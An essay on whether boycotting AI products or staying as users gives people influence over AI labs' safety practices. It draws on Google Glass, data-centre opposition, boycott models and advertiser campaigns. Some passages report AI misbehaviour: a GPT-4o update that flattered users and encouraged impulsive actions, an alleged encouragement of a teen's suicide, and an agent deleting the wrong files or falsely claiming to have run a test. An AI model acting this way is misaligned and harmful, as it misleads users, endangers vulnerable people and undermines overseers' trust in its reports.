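Public discomfort helped end consumer sales of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera. Google began selling it to selected American customers in 2013 for $1,500. People nearby couldn't easily tell whether the wearer was filming them. A Seattle bar announced a ban before most buyers had received their glasses, other businesses followed, and people began calling wearers "Glassholes". Google used the word in etiquette advice it published in early 2014, and it stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015.

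Most people who objected to Google Glass were not customers, and few would have spent $1,500 on it anyway. They made it embarrassing to wear, which a boycott could not have done. They may also have won a limit on its use. In mid-2013, after members of Congress had asked about privacy, Google said it would not approve facial recognition apps for Glass without strong privacy protections. But Glass also had a short battery life and no very compelling use, so it might have failed even if nobody had objected.

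Camera glasses soon returned despite the discomfort with Google Glass. In 2023 Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica launched a new version of their Ray-Ban smart glasses, which start at about $300 and look much like ordinary sunglasses. A light on the frame comes on when the camera is recording, a modest safeguard that Glass lacked. EssilorLuxottica sold over seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. The underlying worry remained, and in 2024 two Harvard students showed that they could use the glasses with face-search software to identify strangers on the street.

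Strangers could punish people for wearing Google Glass because it was easy to notice. The norm against camera glasses weakened considerably once a manufacturer made a cheap, useful pair with a camera that was hard to notice. AI-written text is already harder to notice than either product.

### From public dislike to law

People who can't shame others out of using AI may still be able to vote for limits on it. Worry about ozone helped produce the aerosol ban in this way, and the equivalent worry about AI is currently focused on data centres. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area and about a quarter were in favour (杨, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*). 凤凰网's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026) cites a Heatmap News poll in which 75% opposed a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, when 43% were in favour.

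Politicians in both parties have responded. Byron Donalds, who won Florida's Republican primary for governor in August, had proposed restrictions on data centres in the state. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order on the day of that primary setting strict standards for new data centres. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of big AI companies, and Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on data centres (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)).

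This pressure could cost a lab much more than cancelled subscriptions. If a data centre would bring in $1 billion a year, a six-month delay caused by local opposition would cost the lab $500 million, about ten times the yearly revenue from 200,000 subscribers. An economist quoted in *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026) considers county zoning boards and town halls the biggest threat to Anthropic's ambitions.

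At meetings before Anthropic's share sale, investors repeatedly asked its finance chief, Krishna Rao, how a slowdown in data-centre construction would affect the company. CNBC reported in August that the prospectus would list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* contrasts this with the prospectus of SpaceX, which sells the chatbot Grok. SpaceX warned that Grok's images might provoke a "user or advertiser backlash" but apparently did not mention opposition to AI in general.

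A risk factor in a prospectus is weak evidence of what worries a company's leaders, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing, published in October, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risk factors. One of them warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, links to the company's stance on AI safety. Anthropic was telling investors that politicians might punish it for being too cautious. Political pressure can therefore discourage a lab's safety practices as well as encourage them.

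The proposals on data centres, shares and taxes would not directly improve safety practice either. A county that refuses planning permission may slow a lab down, but it doesn't make the lab test its next model more carefully. Voters who dislike AI might also support stricter testing rules if someone proposed them, but so far they have mostly had the chance to oppose data centres.

### Do people who abstain cause the opposition?

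Opposition to data centres is too common to come only from people who abstain from AI. Suppose 60% of American adults use AI tools. Even if all of the other 40% opposed a local data centre, the remaining 30 points of Gallup's 70% would have to come from users, so half of all users would oppose it too.

The timing is also evidence against abstainers being the main cause. In Heatmap's polls, opposition rose by 33 percentage points in a year, while the number of people using chatbots kept growing, so an increase in abstention probably doesn't explain the change. Someone who lives near a proposed site may oppose it because of electricity bills, water and noise, and still use ChatGPT.

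Abstainers may still have influence out of proportion to their numbers if they organise the meetings, or if neighbours take campaigners more seriously for not using AI tools. The polls can't show this because they record what people think of data centres but not who persuaded them. People may also turn against AI first, over a data centre or a lost job, and give up the tools afterwards. A survey that followed the same people for several years could show which usually comes first.

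## Do people who refuse leave the influence to those who stay?

People who abstain from AI can still vote and campaign, but they give up whatever influence they had as customers. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that this loss could be serious, because when an organisation gets worse, the first people to leave are often those who would have complained most effectively.

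Hirschman's first example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who suffered most from bad service sent their goods by road instead. The railways lost their most demanding critics but little else, because the government covered their deficits. He made a similar point about state schools. If 20 of a school's 400 families write most of the complaints to the head teacher and then move their children to private schools, the school loses 5% of its families and most of its complaints.

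Committed customers can matter more than Spence's model of marginal customers implies, because someone who would never cancel may still send the lab its most useful reports of dangerous behaviour.

Hirschman argued that a company has more reason to listen to complaints when customers can leave. He described a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because participants leave in order to get a policy changed. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to his book, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy or impossible, but may not when it is difficult. Most chatbot subscribers can leave easily, but a company that has built its software around one lab's model is closer to the difficult case.

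### A model of boycotts and votes

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) used a mathematical model to compare leaving a company with voting as one of its owners. In their example, a polluting firm does *h* dollars of harm to the public unless it spends *d* dollars to become clean, so becoming clean is worthwhile for society if *h* is greater than *d*. Each person counts a dollar of harm to others as λ dollars of harm to themselves, where λ is between 0 (completely selfish) and 1.

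In this model, boycotts work by changing prices. Suppose 100 firms each sell the same fixed quantity at $100 a unit, and becoming clean would cost a firm $10 a unit. A fifth of customers then refuse to buy from dirty firms. Some firms become clean to serve them, and firms keep switching until both kinds are equally profitable. At that point, dirty goods cost $98 and clean goods cost $108.

The lower price leads the four-fifths of customers who don't care about pollution to buy more. If customers buy 5% more for every dollar the price falls, and 5% less for every dollar it rises, this group buys 10% more than before. The boycotters now pay $8 more, so they buy 40% less. They used to buy the output of 20 firms, so only 12 firms become clean.

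In general, if a share *b* of customers joins the boycott and there are *N* firms, the number of clean firms is

*bN* − *b*(1 − *b*) × *d*/*t*

where *t* is how far the price must fall for customers to buy one more firm's output (20 cents in the example). The second term is the part of the boycott's effect that price changes undo.

People join a boycott only if they value preventing the harm more than what they give up. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody will boycott unless some people value preventing the harm (λ × *h*) at three-quarters or more of the cost of the clean-up (*d*). If anyone's λ × *h* is below that level, some firms will stay dirty even when society would be better off if they all became clean.

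Voting requires much less altruism than boycotting. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont released a toxic substance, PFOA, into the Ohio River rather than spend $19 million to incinerate it. A later estimate put the harm at $350 million. Someone with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have owned about a hundred-millionth of DuPont, so incineration would have cost that person 19 cents and left everyone else $331 million better off. Almost anyone who cares at all about strangers would vote for incineration, and a majority vote makes the selfish shareholders pay their share too. By contrast, if every firm faced DuPont's choice, nobody would join a boycott unless some customers valued a dollar to a stranger at 4 cents or more of their own money.

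These results depend on strong assumptions. The first are that everyone knows the harm and the cost, that customers can tell clean goods from dirty ones, and that boycotters keep their word, although each could save money by going back to the cheaper product once the firms had changed. The others are that shareholders get a binding vote and that most of them care at least slightly about other people. If most shareholders are completely selfish, voting achieves nothing, and leaving works at least as well.

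Broccardo and colleagues think the model's biggest limitation is that it takes people's values as given. A boycott can change those values, and it can make the news whenever someone famous joins, whereas the press may cover a shareholder vote only twice. They also warn that a boycott can succeed even when the change costs more than it is worth, because people who join don't necessarily consider the cost to everyone else.

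### Users have no vote

People who use ChatGPT or Claude don't get to vote on how the labs test their systems, so the model's main argument for staying doesn't apply to them. Buying shares wouldn't help much either. At Anthropic, the founders will be able to outvote all the other shareholders combined on most matters. Broccardo and colleagues say their voting strategy can't work at Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

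The argument against boycotts is also weaker for AI. Firms in the model always sell everything they can produce, so other customers buy whatever the boycotters leave. A lab sells everything it can produce only when computing capacity is scarce. At other times it loses the sale unless it cuts its prices to attract someone else, and labs rarely change subscription prices. Indifferent buyers may therefore offset less of an AI boycott than the model predicts.

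### What users' ratings teach a model

Users who stay have one kind of influence that owners of most other products lack, because their ratings can help train the next version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. The company improves a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

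The update reached all users on April 25, 2025. It made the model flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks several changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' positive reaction, so in this case listening to users made the company less careful.

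Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring feedback and internal data, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. It then promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if users seemed to like it. QuitGPT, the artists' protests and the Maven campaign never obtained changes like these to how a lab tests its models. OpenAI doesn't say how much users' complaints contributed compared with its own monitoring, but people using the model were much better placed to notice the flattery than people who had refused it.

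However, a refuser gives up very little influence over ratings. Suppose 55% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users prefer honest criticism to flattery, and everyone rates equally often. If 200,000 of them leave, their share falls from 55% to 54.99%. One person who stays and rates every answer carefully has almost no effect either. A detailed report of a dangerous response probably achieves more, if someone at the lab reads it.

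### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. In about 27% of them, users expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as calling it a friend, and in 13% they said they depended on it for work or other tasks. Many users were angry that they had not been given a choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show what most users thought, but the campaign still succeeded.

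Those users were defending a model with known safety problems. OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version in April and said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. In late August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicide.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had selected. Some of the campaigners objected to this safeguard. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used an AI model to sort posts containing the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. About 8% of the 57,419 posts with a clear meaning were mainly about such switching or other changes in the model's behavior. In these posts, users often complained that the model had become more rigid or less capable.

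OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Posting peaked around that date, but the company went ahead. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that earlier feedback had led it to make newer models warmer and easier to customise. The campaigners had therefore changed later products, although they failed to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

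Few of them seemed eager to leave. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu analysed were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Hirschman expected this kind of loyalty to produce voice, but here the model's ability to please people had helped create it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

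The campaigns support the worry that refusers leave influence to people who care less about safety, but they don't show that staying would have helped much. A careful user who posted in favour of the safeguard would have been competing with 6,270 accounts that posted an average of ten times each, often about losing something they loved.

### The case for refusing

In September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. He argued that the labs are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, that they have no serious plan for reducing the risks, and that the government is too close to the industry to have one either. If he is right, complaining to the labs or the government is unlikely to work, and refusal is the option that remains.

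Much of Marcus's evidence comes from people inside the labs. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said the company is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. Marcus is not very worried about human extinction, so his argument doesn't depend on the most extreme forecasts.

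A month later, Marcus published *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), which compared current AI agents to cars with defective brakes. He wants companies to withdraw them until they can be fixed. This condition is clearer than a request for labs to be responsible, although someone would still have to decide when an agent was reliable enough.

Refusing every lab's products avoids one weakness of the ChatGPT boycott, since no money goes to a rival that may have the same problems. But then a single lab can't end the boycott by improving, unless refusers agree to return to whichever lab meets their condition first.

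A common objection is that if Americans refuse AI, Chinese companies will take the lead. Boycotts so far have been much too small to slow the American labs, so they can't have helped China much. Refusers who go back to working without AI don't give Chinese labs any business either. The objection would be more serious if a boycott became large enough to delay new models. It is weaker when refusers are demanding reliability, because a lab that fixes its agents also has a better product to sell abroad.

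Some supporters of boycotts argue that even a small chance of success is enough. NickLaing (2026), in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, asked whether a 5% chance of harming OpenAI or pushing it to reform might justify spending effort or money on the campaign. For an organiser it might, since a 5% chance of preventing, say, $100 million in harm is worth $5 million. But if a million people have to take part, that averages $5 each, or the price of a week's subscription. Someone who loses several hours of work a week by refusing may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it.

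The author disclosed in the post that their organisation, OneDay Health, had received free credits from OpenAI and was still using one of its models in a tool for clinical decisions. A person can sincerely support a boycott and still find one use of AI too valuable to give up.

### The case for staying

One argument for staying is that safety-minded people need to understand AI. Someone who has watched an agent delete the wrong files, or falsely claim to have run a test, can describe the problem to a regulator more precisely than someone who has only read about it. People who help write a school's or company's AI policy are also more credible if they know what the tools do well.

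Learning how a model fails does not require using AI every day. A few weeks of testing may be enough, and a researcher could do that on an employer's account while refusing AI for everything else. Heavy use may also weaken people's skills, as some non-users in O'Brien and colleagues' survey feared.

Another argument is that people who become more productive can do more good with the time or money they gain. Suppose a freelance translator pays $240 a year for a chatbot and earns $3,000 more because of it. The translator could give $1,000 to an organisation that tests AI models independently and still be $1,760 better off. Losing the $240 would reduce the revenue of a lab that takes in $50 billion a year by about one part in 200 million, while the $1,000 donation would equal one part in 10,000 of a testing organisation's $10 million budget.

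These proportions don't measure how much safety each dollar buys, but they make it likely that the donation does more good than cancelling would. The argument works only if the translator donates and wouldn't have done so otherwise. It also fails for anyone who earns nothing extra from AI, because that person could cancel and donate the $240.

Refusing can also take more business from a careful lab than from its less careful rivals. Suppose 1,000 people worry about safety, and 800 of them would choose the lab they consider most careful if they used AI at all. If all 1,000 refuse, that lab loses 800 customers and its rivals lose 200. The refusers have reduced the reward for being careful. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude, as some people did in February, avoids this problem if the customer is right about which lab is safer.

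This won't persuade people who think that even the most careful lab is making the world more dangerous, because they don't want that lab to grow faster, even at a rival's expense. Customers may also reward the lab with the best reputation rather than the one with the best safeguards.

### Buying on conditions

Large customers can tell a lab what they require before they sign a contract, so they don't have to choose between accepting a product as it is and refusing it. They know what they would lose by going without it, and they can negotiate with the lab directly, without persuading thousands of others to join them.

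In June 2020, Unilever, which owns brands such as Dove, announced that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter in the United States for the rest of the year because of hate speech and divisive content. Broccardo and colleagues use this as an example of a commitment that others can easily verify, which makes it more believable than an individual's promise to boycott. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a wider campaign against Facebook that July.

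In September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with a group of large advertisers on common definitions of harmful content and on outside checks. Facebook also agreed to an independent audit of its content-removal figures, which the accounting firm EY completed in 2022. Civil rights groups, which had organised the July campaign, were also demanding these changes. Still, the advertisers obtained an audit, which individual users have rarely managed.

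Facebook's big advertisers had less financial power over the company than an AI lab's large customers do now. By one estimate, Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers supplied about 6% of its advertising revenue in 2019, whereas Anthropic's five biggest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue.

Businesses that buy AI have won better protection for their data. In March 2023, OpenAI said it would stop training models on data that customers sent through its pay-per-use service unless they agreed. It said this and other changes followed feedback from those customers. That spring, Samsung banned its staff from using chatbots after engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI launched a version for large companies, promised not to train on their conversations, and cited an outside audit of its security.

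This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI changed its terms to win business customers. But the conditions protected the buyers themselves, and a security audit does not test whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Large customers can also demand less safety, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. Setting conditions on purchases gives influence to customers with large contracts, whether they want more safety or less.

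Public bodies may be better placed to ask for safeguards that protect other people. A university or health service could refuse to renew a contract unless the lab let outsiders test its models and published the results. One such customer might be too small to succeed, but fifty setting the same condition would be harder to ignore, and the lab could satisfy them all by arranging the tests once.

### When employees stay and object

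Employees know far more than customers about how a lab tests its models, so they should be able to press it for changes most effectively. But the lab can fire them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

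The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

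The public statements don't show who is right. A lab has good reasons to control some information, such as details that would help someone get around its safeguards, and an employee could break rules against sharing it while trying to make a model safer. But even if OpenAI applied its policy fairly, the dismissals could discourage others from sharing information. Outside evaluators depend on what researchers tell them, and a researcher who isn't sure what they may share now has a strong reason to say less.

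Some employees speak more openly once they have left. Marcus quotes an interview with David Robinson, a writer who had recently left a job in the AI industry. Robinson said that nobody in the industry was being safe enough, and that safety work was still run too much like a start-up. He could describe that work from experience, and his former employer could no longer fire him.
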